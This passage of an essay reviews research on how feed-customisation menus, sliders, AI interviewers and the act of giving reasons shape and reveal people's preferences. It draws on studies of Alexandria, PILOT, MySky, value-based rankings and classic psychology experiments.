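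Alexandria has no fixed total, so a user could set all 78 sliders to 1, and adding values doesn't force the averages down. People might still spread their effort, perhaps raising a few values related to learning and then feeling that they had dealt with the subject. The average for "Cognitive needs", which covers knowledge and understanding, fell from 0.58 in a single framework to 0.22 in the full library, where several other values also concern knowledge. Someone who stopped after three such sliders would leave the same record as someone who carefully picked the three best. Simple neglect is a less convincing explanation, since full-library participants set a larger share of the available values than the others did, 48.9% against 34.5%.

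It also matters what a smaller weight does to the feed. Halving the weights for wisdom and cheerfulness left the order of posts unchanged, and so does multiplying any set of weights by the same positive number c, because each post's score changes from s = r · w to

r · (cw) = c(r · w) = cs.

If s_A > s_B, then cs_A > cs_B, so post A still comes before post B. Only the weights' relative sizes affect the ranking.

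Some of the displacement in Alexandria could be a change of this harmless kind. "Wisdom" fell from 0.68 to 0.33, "Quality of Content" from 0.68 to 0.36, and "Knowledgeable People" from 0.65 to 0.31, each losing about half its weight. "Equality" lost about six-sevenths, so its weight appears to have fallen relative to theirs. But the small-menu figures for "Wisdom" and "Quality of Content" come from separate groups with separate lists, and nobody in either group weighed one against the other. Kolluri and colleagues compared only the average weights. To find out whether displacement affects what people see, researchers would need to compare how settings from both kinds of menu rank the same posts.

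A longer list can also change the feed without anyone intending it. Suppose a user likes informative posts and funny posts equally. She finds five sliders that suit the informative ones ("Wisdom", "Accuracy", "Knowledge, Informativeness", "Knowledgeable People" and "Adding factual information") and two that suit the funny ones ("Adding humor" and "Cheerful"), and sets all seven to 1. An informative post with the top score of 2 on each of its five values gets 10 points, while a funny post with top scores on both of its values gets 4. To make them equal, she would have to turn each of the five informative sliders down to 0.4, but the panel doesn't show this.

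Decision analysts call a version of this problem the splitting bias, in which dividing one objective into several raises the total weight people give it. Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments that tested for the bias, and all five detected it. Two of the studies they cite found it even among people who had been warned to avoid it. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias* suggests this may happen because people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Alexandria's participants, who seem to have left most of their sliders at full strength, may have done something similar. But when Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, they found no evidence of a general tendency to weight all objectives equally.

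### How far menus shift choices elsewhere

Psychologists have tested the influence of menus more directly by giving people the same options grouped differently. People tend to spread money or choices across the categories they see, so splitting a category into smaller ones increases its total share. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) called this partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*.

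In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020) repeated one of these experiments with 121 people at an American university. Participants divided a financial aid budget among six bands of family income. Five of the bands covered incomes up to $75,000 in one group's list, but only one did in the other group's. Families with incomes up to $75,000 received 94.7% of the money from the first group and 49.4% from the second. In the original experiment, the shares were 95.9% and 47.7%.

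An equal split would have given those families 83% with one list and 17% with the other, so participants did not just divide the money evenly. They favoured poorer families with both lists, but the choice of list still changed the share by 45 percentage points. The effect also appeared in a second experiment, in which participants saw both lists and could tell that the bands were arbitrary. This makes it less likely that they took the bands as a hint about what the university wanted.

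Other replications have had mixed results. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2018), in *Partition Dependence in Consumer Choice*, tried to repeat an experiment in which the arrangement of sweets in bowls had influenced which ones people took. In three experiments with 300 participants, they found no such effect in adults. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, had more success with probability estimates in a study of 603 people. Whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week is a question with two possible answers, while which day will be the hottest has seven, and people's estimates for Sunday shifted accordingly. The effects were weaker than in the original study and did not reliably extend to a choice between bets. Ding and Feldman also report that Feldman and another colleague replicated the 2005 work.

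Adding an option can influence choices even when few people pick it. *Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment in which people chose a cheap camera and a mid-range one about equally often. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, about half chose the mid-range one and a quarter chose each of the others. In the related attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals makes that rival more popular. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* found this pattern in real wine purchases. However, *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* notes that other researchers have questioned how robust it is in consumer choice. These effects concern picking one option from a set, so they apply more directly to a feed control with three presets than to Alexandria's sliders. A designer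 who wanted more people to choose a moderately political feed could add a very political one.

Alexandria's users do something closer to dividing a budget among categories, the task for which the evidence of menu effects is strongest. Fox and colleagues found weaker effects among people with stronger or more accessible preferences, which suggests that users who arrive with no particular values in mind are the most susceptible. But caring about a subject may not be enough to protect people from these effects. Many participants in Xing and colleagues' study received financial aid themselves, at a university where aid had been publicly debated. These recipients gave slightly more to poorer families than the other participants did, but the researchers found no evidence that the lists influenced them less.

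## Seeing what a setting does to the feed

A menu can influence people before they see any re-ordered posts. Once the posts appear, users can also learn what their settings do. A user sets a weight, looks at the feed, compares it with the old one or with what she had hoped for, and revises the weight. If she asks for wisdom and gets motivational slogans, for instance, she learns how the system interprets the word.

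She can learn this only if the change is visible and she can trace it to her own setting. As in the example of wisdom and cheerfulness, a user can move a slider a long way without changing the order of the posts. Feeds also change for other reasons, such as new posts arriving. A user who mistakes the cause may change a setting that was fine.

### Finding the cause of a bad feed

In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a tool for Bluesky and watched people go through these steps with it. Seven people tried an early version that let them filter posts by author or keyword, or give some posts more weight. Ten people, including two of the seven, then compared three versions of an expanded tool.

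Several participants in the first study said that seeing the feed change immediately after an edit gave them confidence. This effect was strongest for filters, which visibly remove posts, and weakest for weights, which only reorder them. Two participants tried extreme weights to see what would happen. This is a sensible way to learn what a control does, but the resulting weight is weak evidence of how much they wanted more of the posts it applies to.

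In the second study, six of the ten participants noticed a problem by reading the feed. Each time, the tool had changed the feed in the way the person wanted, but too much. One person asked for more food posts and got little else. Another decided to avoid the strongest setting in future and did so with the next version, so that person's later settings reflected experience with the tool as well as their wishes.

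Participants found it harder to work out what had caused a problem. One saw a post in a language they couldn't read, guessed which source it came from, removed that source, saw no change and moved on. Another was about to add more filters when they discovered that one of their existing filters matched no posts. The fullest version of the tool listed every rule a participant had made, but some participants still couldn't predict how their rules would combine.

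### Whether people recognise the feed they asked for

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested visibility more formally, using the 19 values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of what motivates people across cultures. They measured recognisability, which is how often users can pick out the feed ranked by their chosen values from an unlabelled pair.

In their first study, 141 American users of X completed a 57-question survey of their personal values. Each then compared four pairs of 20-post feeds. Both feeds in each pair drew on the same pool of roughly 270 posts from the participant's own For You feed. One kept X's order, and the other ranked the posts by a single value the participant had rated highly. The researchers named and defined the value, then asked which feed contained more of it.

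Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied widely between values, as this selection shows.

| Value | Meaning | Comparisons | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Influence and the right to command | 4 | 100.0% |
| Rule conformity | Compliance with rules and laws | 16 | 93.8% |
| Caring | Devotion to people one cares about | 39 | 89.7% |
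| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and change | 18 | 66.7% |
| Self-directed actions | Freedom to decide what one does | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity | Avoiding upsetting other people | 17 | 47.1% |

The highest and lowest figures are the least reliable. Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in 16, so the perfect score for dominance is weak evidence. With 17 comparisons, the true rate for interpersonal conformity could plausibly be between about 24% and 71%. The evidence for the gap between caring and self-directed actions is stronger.

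X's own ranking may explain part of this gap. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured how strongly each value appeared in participants' usual feeds, giving more weight to posts near the top, hedonism scored 8.86 and stimulation 7.13. Values with a social focus averaged only 1.55. Someone who asks for excitement from a feed that is already full of it may see little difference and conclude the slider is broken.

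A score of 76.1% also makes the feeds sound easier to recognise than they were, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose that people truly recognise the right feed in a share k of comparisons and guess in the rest. Their rate of correct answers, p, is then

p = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2p − 1.

If p is 0.761, k is about 0.52, so this simple model, which ignores partial hunches, implies that people saw the value in their feed about half the time.

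### Changing more than one slider

The second study gave 250 people sliders for all 19 values, which moved in steps of 0.25. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a group that could change up to a set number of sliders, from one to five, or to a group that could change all 19. Participants watched the feed re-order as they moved the sliders. They then saw four more pairs of feeds, built from new posts, and tried to pick the feed in each pair that followed their settings.

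They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall. The rate was 72.6% for people who changed one slider and 61.5% for those who changed more. Under the guessing model, true recognition was about 45% of comparisons in the first group and 23% in the second. In their main analysis, the researchers tested for a steady decline with each extra slider and found no significant trend. The drop after the first slider came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming, although an earlier pilot with 150 people showed a similar pattern.

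Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that people struggle to keep several values in mind at once. The formula may also contribute. If a user sets four values to 1, a post that scores 3 out of 6 on each of them gets 12 points, while a post that scores 6 on one and 0 on the others gets 6. The top of the feed can then fill with posts that express several values moderately, and none of them may look like a clear example of anything the user asked for.

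Participants might also have recognised X's usual ranking and picked the other feed, so the researchers repeated the one-slider and 19-slider conditions with randomly shuffled posts in place of X's ranking. The results were similar. Participants therefore seem to have recognised something about their settings. They would have less help in everyday use, because the test showed two feeds side by side, whereas people adjusting the sliders saw only the current feed and had to remember the previous one. The study also did not measure whether participants preferred the feeds they had made.

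### When settings differ from personal values

For each of the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders, the researchers compared the settings with the person's survey answers. The average correlation was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Individual correlations were positive for 93.6% of participants but statistically significant for only 38.3%, partly because a correlation based on just 19 values has to reach about 0.46 to count as significant.

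Squaring 0.39 gives 0.15, so a typical person's survey answers account for around 15% of the variation in their settings. Unreliability in either measure would make the relationship look weaker than it is. But participants took the survey shortly before using the sliders, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

A separate study, in which 13 people thought aloud while using the sliders, suggests other reasons why the match was loose. One participant cared about nature but turned its slider down, expecting that people on X would "amplify the worst part of it". A system that corrected the setting to match the survey would have brought back the posts the participant was trying to avoid.

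Other participants used values as stand-ins for topics. One raised "Achievement" to get posts about AI and found that it also brought up a motivational speaker they liked. Seeing the result helped this participant find something they had not thought to ask for, but the setting was still weak evidence of how much they valued achievement. Several people had trouble predicting what the sliders would do. A low correlation could therefore come from a deliberate choice, a workaround or a misunderstanding.

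Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no relationship between the order of posts in X's feed and their order in the feeds people configured. The average rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was 0.06, so about 53% of pairs of posts appeared in the same order in both. They interpret this as a sign that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. The low correlation does show that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but a random shuffle would also give a τ close to zero.

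### Requirements people notice when a post breaks them

Some wishes occur to people only when they see something they don't want. Someone looking for a flat might not mention noise until an agent shows her one above a nightclub. Example critiquing is a search method that makes use of this. The program shows a few options, the user says what is wrong with them, and the program updates its model of her preferences before showing more.

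Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, improved the method by adding options chosen to bring out preferences the user might have but had not stated. In tests with real and simulated users, these suggestions prompted people to state more preferences and raised their chance of finding their favourite item by up to 78%. This measure assumes that the user has a favourite item, but a feed has no single right post, so success is harder to define.

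Recent tools use much the same process. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of software that scores texts and records by criteria users can edit, one participant noticed that losing blood is more serious for children than for adults, and added "Age" to a list that already included "Blood Loss". PILOT users nearly always created filters to exclude posts just after seeing something they disliked. One banned the words "AI" and "GPT" after seeing posts about generative AI.

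A complaint about a post doesn't always show what the person disliked about it. The simplest version of PILOT had buttons for asking for more or less of a post, and seven of the ten participants saw the system misinterpret their reasons. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design. The fullest version broke each post down into topics that people could click separately, so a participant who saw a post about Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for more of one and less of the other.

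People can also draw too broad a rule from one bad example. One participant emptied their feed by excluding a dietary term by keyword, because the filter also removed useful posts that only mentioned the term. They got those posts back by switching to a rule that matched the topic rather than the word, and could then explain the difference. The first filter poorly described what they wanted, even though they had written it in response to a real post.

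People can't easily describe the whole feed they want by critiquing single posts. Six participants wanted more variety, more balance or a steady supply of unfamiliar posts, but none could ask for this directly. One wanted perhaps a tenth of the feed to ignore their preferences.

### Standards that shift during judgement

Looking at results can also change the standard people judge them by. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this criteria drift. They watched nine software developers grade a language model's attempts to pick out names, such as "Nike", from tweets.

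Five of the developers wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of error. They also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how the model's answers varied, they wanted to accept answers that were mostly proper nouns. The developers had to grade some answers before they knew what their criteria were. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said.

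Adding a criterion after seeing a new error looks a lot like preference discovery. Loosening the rule about proper nouns is more ambiguous, because the developers may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or may have lowered their expectations to suit the model. A feed user might likewise ask for no political quarrels, find that local news always brings a few, and then ask only for fewer. Her new setting would be the same whether she had reconsidered what she wanted or given up on getting it.

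Shankar and colleagues doubt that the developers' criteria would have settled with more time, since the criteria depended on the answers being judged. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether such changes are genuine or just a response to the outputs shown. Language models that wrote criteria while looking at outputs also tailored them to those outputs. This suggests that a shift in criteria does not by itself show that someone has discovered a preference.

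*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes the goal a user first states from the goal they endorse after a long interaction with an AI system. It argues that the interaction may help form the later goal, in which case studying the first goal could not have revealed it. In one of its examples, a designer starts out wanting a simple chart and comes to care more about accessibility after exploring alternatives. The two goals could also differ because the first was badly worded. *iRULER* (2026), a study of tools for assessing writing, describes this more modest kind of revision. When participants applied their own marking criteria to real samples, they found logical flaws in the criteria and made the descriptions more precise. Their standards may have stayed the same while the wording improved.

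Researchers can estimate how far people's standards have moved by asking them to judge the same thing twice. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used this method in a study where people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves. People rated a control idea in both waves, and the change in its rating showed how much ratings had shifted for reasons other than better ideas. For example, if the average rating of the AI's ideas rose by 0.6 points and the control idea's rating rose by 0.4, only 0.2 points would count as real improvement. A feed study could likewise ask people to rate the same set of posts twice and check whether their ratings changed.

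General preferences may be steadier than the standards people apply to particular cases. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions, written about 22 months earlier, of how an AI model should behave, and 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences. But participants only had to agree with their earlier words, which is easier than answering again from scratch. Someone could also still want a polite assistant or a thoughtful feed but change their mind about which examples count as polite or thoughtful.

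### Controls that do nothing

Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) found in *The illusion of control* that people were more satisfied with a feed with controls, whether or not the controls did anything. When the feed didn't match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the control worked at random.

This could produce convincing but false evidence of learning. Suppose a user moves a fake slider, dislikes the feed she gets, assumes she chose the wrong setting and tries another. If the next random batch happens to suit her, she stops. To a researcher reading the log, she would seem to be refining her preferences step by step, even though her settings had no effect on the feed.

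The effect on satisfaction now looks much smaller than it did in 2018. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, ran a larger experiment in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). They recruited from a random sample of American households and analysed results from 762 people, who each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity. Others had a slider that looked the same but divided the shuffled posts into seven groups and showed one group at each position. The rest had no slider.

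In the earlier work, a fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new experiment, the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same scale, between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no control. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users also found little difference.

The averages are low partly because only 28% of people with the fake slider used it. Those who used either slider were slightly more satisfied, apparently because they felt more in control. Using the fake one raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. Hsu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expected the slider to help and judged the feed accordingly. Pressing a button that only swapped the first two threads did not noticeably increase satisfaction, nor did shuffling the feed, so clicking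 and novelty are less likely explanations. But participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have been easier to please in ways the analysis didn't capture.

The 2018 result may not have been purely a placebo effect either. Hsu and colleagues point out that participants in that study saw only ten posts at a time, so moving even a broken slider gave them something new to read. In the 2025 experiment, people could get more posts by scrolling. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also gives reason for caution. It reports 17 experiments outside social media, with 10,825 participants, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome.

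Even a small placebo effect is a problem for studies that rely on how much control people feel they have. All seven participants in the first PILOT study felt they had more agency than on their usual platforms, but nobody used a fake version for comparison. Goyal and colleagues sensibly treat this result as a description of how the tool felt during a short session. To show that a feed control helps people work out what they want, a study would need to compare it with one that looks the same but does nothing.

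Blind recognition tests give better evidence because they don't depend on how people feel about the control, but the choice of comparison matters. If a fake slider just shuffled the posts, people might still be able to tell the result from X's usual ranking because it looked unfamiliar. They could not reliably tell it from another shuffled feed, so a score well above 50% against a shuffled feed would mean that the settings had a visible effect.

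### Tracing a post back to a slider

MySky, the Bluesky feed with sliders for engaging and constructive posts, tries to show people how their settings affect what they see. Jonathan Stray, a researcher behind the project, reports in *MySky*, a September 2026 article from AT Protocol, that over 60,000 people use the feed each day. That figure doesn't measure how many of them have ever moved a slider.

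The settings panel follows the order in which the software builds the feed. Users first set the share of posts that comes from each source, including accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, and popular posts from across the network. Raising one share lowers the others. In a screenshot that DiResta and Kramer published, accounts the user follows supply 30% of posts. Raising this to 50% would mean taking 20 percentage points from the other sources. Users can see this trade-off in the panel, whereas independent sliders would let them ask for more of everything.

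The next part of the panel controls ranking. MySky predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post and scores how constructive the post is. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the constructiveness score rewards qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and respect, and penalises scapegoating and moral outrage. An angry post can still score well. By default, engagement and constructiveness count equally. A last stage moves posts down if the same author or topic appears too often.

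A user who sees only the finished feed might not know which of these stages put a post near the top. MySky's "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel shows where a post came from and how much each part of the ranking contributed to its position.

The experience of PILOT's users suggests that this kind of explanation helps mainly when something has gone wrong. Six of the ten did not want numbers on every post as they read, and five said they would open an explanation only if a post seemed out of place. The users preferred summaries of the whole feed, such as the share of posts their filters were hiding. Two pointed out that explaining why a post appeared does not show what would happen if they changed a rule. MySky's users can find that out by moving a slider and looking at the feed again.

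Stray says that MySky will soon let people describe their ideal feed in their own words, with a language model scoring each post against the description. This would let users ask for things that no slider covers. It could also make results harder to trace, because a user who got the wrong posts would have to work out which part of her description had led the model to score them too highly.

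## Being questioned about what one wants

People who describe a feed in their own words have to think of everything that matters to them. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not mention sarcasm or political jokes, but an interviewer could ask about them beforehand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an AI interviewer to do this and tested it with 400 people. They think the articulation gap, the difference between what people want and what they manage to describe, is a major reason custom feeds are not more common.

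### Three stages of questions

The interviewer, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5, first asks what the person hopes to get from the feed and how they want to feel while reading it. It then asks which topics belong in the feed, which related topics might be welcome and which would spoil it. Last, it asks about the quality of posts, such as whether they should be factual or opinionated. In one interview about food, it asked how sharp the humour should be, from playful teasing to "full-on spicy takes".

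The model asks one question at a time, usually with a few example answers, and aims for two or three questions per stage. After each answer, the user marks the preference as mild, ordinary or essential. The model's instructions require it to make clear that users need not have a preference, and allow it to suggest only kinds of post that are common on the network. At the end, users can add or correct things before the model turns the conversation into a specification.

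A language model then applies the specification in two steps. It removes posts on irrelevant topics, then scores the quality of each remaining post from 0 to 1 to set their order. When the researchers combined the steps, posts on topics a user had ruled out sometimes scored well for their other qualities.

The table compares one participant's first description, which was two sentences long, with the specification that came out of the interview.

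| Aspect | First description | After the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Not mentioned | The United States, plus foreign events that clearly affect it |
| Content | Reliable, well-sourced news | Verified facts, brief background and a link to the source |
| Tone | Unbiased | Nonpartisan and calm, assertive only when the evidence is strong |
| Posts to exclude | Fake or misrepresented stories | Also rumours presented as fact, and pure opinion |
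| Posts to push down | Not mentioned | Those with too many figures, too many emojis or no link, among others |

The participant may well have wanted American news all along and thought it too obvious to mention. They are less likely to have arrived with a view about emojis. The model may have added that detail when it wrote up the conversation, and a user who skims a long specification could easily approve it without noticing.

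### The experiment

The participants were Americans who used X and worked on crowdsourcing sites. Each listed a few kinds of feed they might enjoy, picked one and described it unaided. The software used this description to build a baseline feed. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to either the interview or written guidance for a second attempt. The guidance was to consider what they would use the feed for, which topics they wanted, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritise or avoid. It was similar in content to the interview but included no follow-up questions.

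The software built both feeds from the same pool of up to 20,000 Bluesky posts and showed them side by side in random order. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each, then said which feed they preferred. The table includes an earlier pilot with 102 people.

| Study and method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
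| Main experiment, written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| Pilot, interview | 40% | 22% | 38% |
| Pilot, written guidance | 31% | 44% | 25% |

In the main experiment, the preference for the interview feed over the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.004), and so was the difference between the two groups (p = 0.028). Practice is unlikely to explain that difference, because both groups described their feeds twice.

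Ratings of individual posts improved modestly. Participants approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feed, compared with 50% in the baseline, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, the interview replaced roughly one post they disliked with one they approved of. Written guidance produced no reliable gain.

Written guidance failed, which suggests that people need more than a list of things to think about. Some participants found it hard to know what to write, and one was afraid of "getting it wrong somehow". But many hardly changed their first description. Some of them may have been able to say more but not bothered, since they were doing paid work and had just described the same feed, whereas the interview made it harder to stop early.

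The experiment also lacked a group in which GPT-5 expanded the user's first description without asking any questions. An interview produced a long specification that sorted posts into graded categories, with examples of each, and that detail may have helped the ranking model regardless of the user's answers. If GPT-5 did as well without the interview, its general knowledge of good posts would explain the gain, and the articulation gap would matter less.

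Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it. People who did the interview rated their success at the task 17.1 out of 20, compared with 15.1 for those with written guidance. Participants gave these ratings while the software was still building the feeds, so those who did the interview felt more successful before they had seen any result.

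### What the questions brought out

Some questions recovered information that people had left out. One participant asked for news of "my community" without saying where they lived. The interviewer asked and learned that it was northeast Ohio, and the participant later praised the feed's local focus. Another asked for sports scores and trade rumours, then told the interviewer which four leagues and competitions they followed. None of the four was in soccer, but their baseline feed was mostly about it. These people knew what they wanted and could say it in a few words, but had not realised that they needed to include these details.

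Other answers could have formed during the interview. A fan of the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners gave only the team names at first. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or could show some excitement, and the fan chose "factual" and marked it essential. They later preferred the interview feed because the baseline contained many opinions. The fan may have disliked sports opinions for years, or they may never have considered the choice before the interviewer asked and then judged the posts by the answer they had just given.

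Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Reusing them saves typing and doesn't show that the answers were insincere, but it lets the suggestions influence answers partly as a menu would. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people often construct preferences during such an exchange. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional and letting users revise their answers.

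### Feeds that followed too many instructions

Many of the people who preferred their baseline feed complained that the interview had made the new feed too narrow. One called it "extremely repetitive", while others described the baseline as broader or more balanced. In the pilot, participants approved of 67% of posts in the interview feed and 60% in the baseline, but barely preferred the interview feed overall. Rating posts one by one can't reveal this problem, because a person may like each of 20 similar posts and still not want all 20 in their feed.

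A detailed specification can also rule out posts that would have been good enough. One Star Wars fan got more relevant posts from the baseline, although both descriptions mentioned Star Wars. The pool contained a limited number of Star Wars posts, and each extra requirement made it harder for them to score well. The interviewer could not check the pool, so it could help people describe posts that it did not contain.

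Additional answers can obscure the preference that matters most. One pilot participant first asked for positive posts that would help them learn and discover new places and ideas. This description gave positivity a high priority because it mentioned little else. The interview then moved on to fashion and produced about 170 words, including details about how high-fashion ateliers work. The participant preferred the baseline because it had more positive posts.

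In the pilot, people who strongly preferred the baseline had tended to include details they didn't care much about, while many of those who preferred the interview feed had been good at telling the interviewer when they had no preference. Popowski and colleagues added the importance ratings after the pilot to address this. That change may partly explain the better result in the main experiment, but the pilot's near tie was already uncertain because only about half of its 102 participants did the interview.

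### Whether people became harder to please

The result closest to a change of taste is that people who had been interviewed rated their baseline posts lower than people with written guidance rated theirs (odds ratio 1.36, p = 0.012). Roughly, if half of the interviewed group's ratings were above neutral, about 58% of the other group's would be. Everyone had described the baseline before being randomly assigned to a group, so the two groups' baseline feeds should have been about equally good.

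Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more demanding because they had to work out what they did and did not want. If so, the interview both helped people describe their standards for posts and changed those standards.

Contrast is another possible explanation, since participants rated both feeds together and a mediocre post can look worse beside a good one. The interviewed group had an improved feed for comparison, while many people with written guidance compared two feeds that looked much the same.

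The size of the effects gives some reason to doubt that contrast is the whole explanation. The study's statistical model puts all the ratings on one scale. With the interviewed group's baseline posts set at 0, their interview posts are at 0.25. The other group's baseline posts are at 0.31, and the posts they got after written guidance are at 0.37. So the interviewed group rated their improved feed no higher than the other group rated a feed built from an unaided first attempt.

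If people had only judged the 40 posts against one another, the interview posts should have gained about as much as the baseline posts lost, and the average across both feeds would be similar in the two groups. The average was 0.125 in the interviewed group and 0.34 in the other, a difference of about 0.22. The p-value of 0.012 implies a margin of error of about 0.24 on the difference between the baselines, and the margin on the difference between the averages is probably similar. Contrast between the posts could therefore still explain all of the drop in the baseline ratings.

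Disappointment could also have lowered the ratings of both feeds, even if people's tastes had not changed. Someone who spends time describing their ideal feed, and feels that it went well, may expect better posts than a limited pool can supply.

A fairer test would have people rate the baseline before seeing anything else. The pilot came close because it showed the feeds one at a time in random order, so participants who saw the baseline first could not yet compare it with the other feed. If those who had done the interview still rated it lower, contrast between the feeds could not be the reason, though disappointment might be. The pilot would have only about 25 such people in each group, too few to detect a difference of this size reliably.

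### Jams, courses and posters

Questions might also lead people to adopt standards they don't really hold. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little direct access to the causes of their own responses. When people explain a choice, they often rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it. *Stranger than Fiction* discusses a study in which the position of stockings on display seemed to affect which pair people chose. One of its invented shoppers hears "why?" as a request to justify her choice, looks for a justification, and comes to believe, wrongly, that she picked the brightest pair.

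In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested whether giving reasons for preferences affects them. Forty-nine students rated strawberry jams. The jams' rankings by *Consumer Reports* experts ranged from 1st to 44th, according to JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than students who did not.

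In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Evaluating many attributes also made the courses seem more alike. A feed interview or a library of 78 sliders could have a similar effect, since each prompts people to consider many qualities that may not have mattered to them before.

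Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of a good preference, because someone who likes the 44th-ranked jam best is not making a mistake. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) made this objection to the earlier work and used people's own later satisfaction instead. The researchers showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, including two captioned photographs of cats. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest answered questions about their studies and career plans. All the women then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

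Women who had given reasons chose an art poster less often (64%) than women who had not (95%). About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned them and asked whether they had kept the poster and hung it up, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a score combining their answers, with an average near zero, the women who had given reasons scored -0.26 and the others 0.26. Yet when they made their choice, the women who gave reasons had liked their poster at least as much as the others did.

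Wilson and colleagues think it is much easier to mention a joke on a poster than to put the appeal of a Monet into words. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them (1.95 against 0.92 per poster), although almost nobody in the comparison group wanted one. Their ratings then closely followed their stated reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Once the posters were on their walls, the reasons presumably faded and the women went back to judging pictures in their usual way. A feed user might similarly tell an interviewer that she wants practical tips, which are easy to name, and never mention the writers' voices that had kept her reading.

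The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the main result suggests. Only eight women chose a humorous poster after giving reasons. Women who gave reasons but still chose art were also less satisfied than those who chose art without giving reasons (-0.10 versus 0.23), even though, under this explanation, they had little reason to regret their choice. Perhaps they had picked the art poster they liked less, or explaining a choice lowers satisfaction in some other way. With so few people, the difference could also be due to chance.

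Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, offer a simpler account of why deliberation changes choices. They argue that it causes delay, during which the first response weakens and alternatives have time to emerge. Nearly everyone's first response in the poster study was probably to choose art, so anything that weakened it would have increased the share of humorous posters. On this account, thinking longer makes choices worse when the first response was a good guide and better when it was not. A weaker first response might help the man who stops at political quarrels in bed.

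### Whether thinking makes preferences less stable

Some experiments suggest that deliberation makes people's answers less consistent. In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) had people rate the same things twice, 40 to 50 minutes apart. They told some participants to think hard about each item and others to go with their first impression. The table shows how far the ratings moved on average, on a scale spanning 50 points.

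| Items | Participants | Change after deliberation | Change after first impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 |
| Jellybeans | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 |

In the jellybean experiment, people told neither to deliberate nor to go by first impressions changed their ratings by 3.44 points, about as much as those who went by first impressions. Deliberation therefore seems to have made people less consistent, rather than quick judgement making them more consistent. Kellogg Insight (2010), an article from Nordgren's business school, reports that deliberation made no difference when people had little information, but led them to weigh complex information differently from one occasion to the next.

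These differences are small and, for the characters and paintings, only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The deliberation was also brief. In the first session, people who thought hard about the Chinese characters spent 4.62 seconds on each, compared with 2.40 seconds for the others. An extra two seconds may be enough to disturb a first impression but not to reach a considered view, and it is very different from an interview with six or more questions.

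Results in this area have not always held up. Dijksterhuis also argued that people make better complex decisions after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* (Calvillo and Penaloza, 2009) reported further failures to replicate that effect. These failures don't refute the jam and poster studies, which made a different comparison. But those studies were small and were done before psychologists commonly registered their analysis plans in advance, so their exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that giving reasons can change a preference.

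### Values held without reasons

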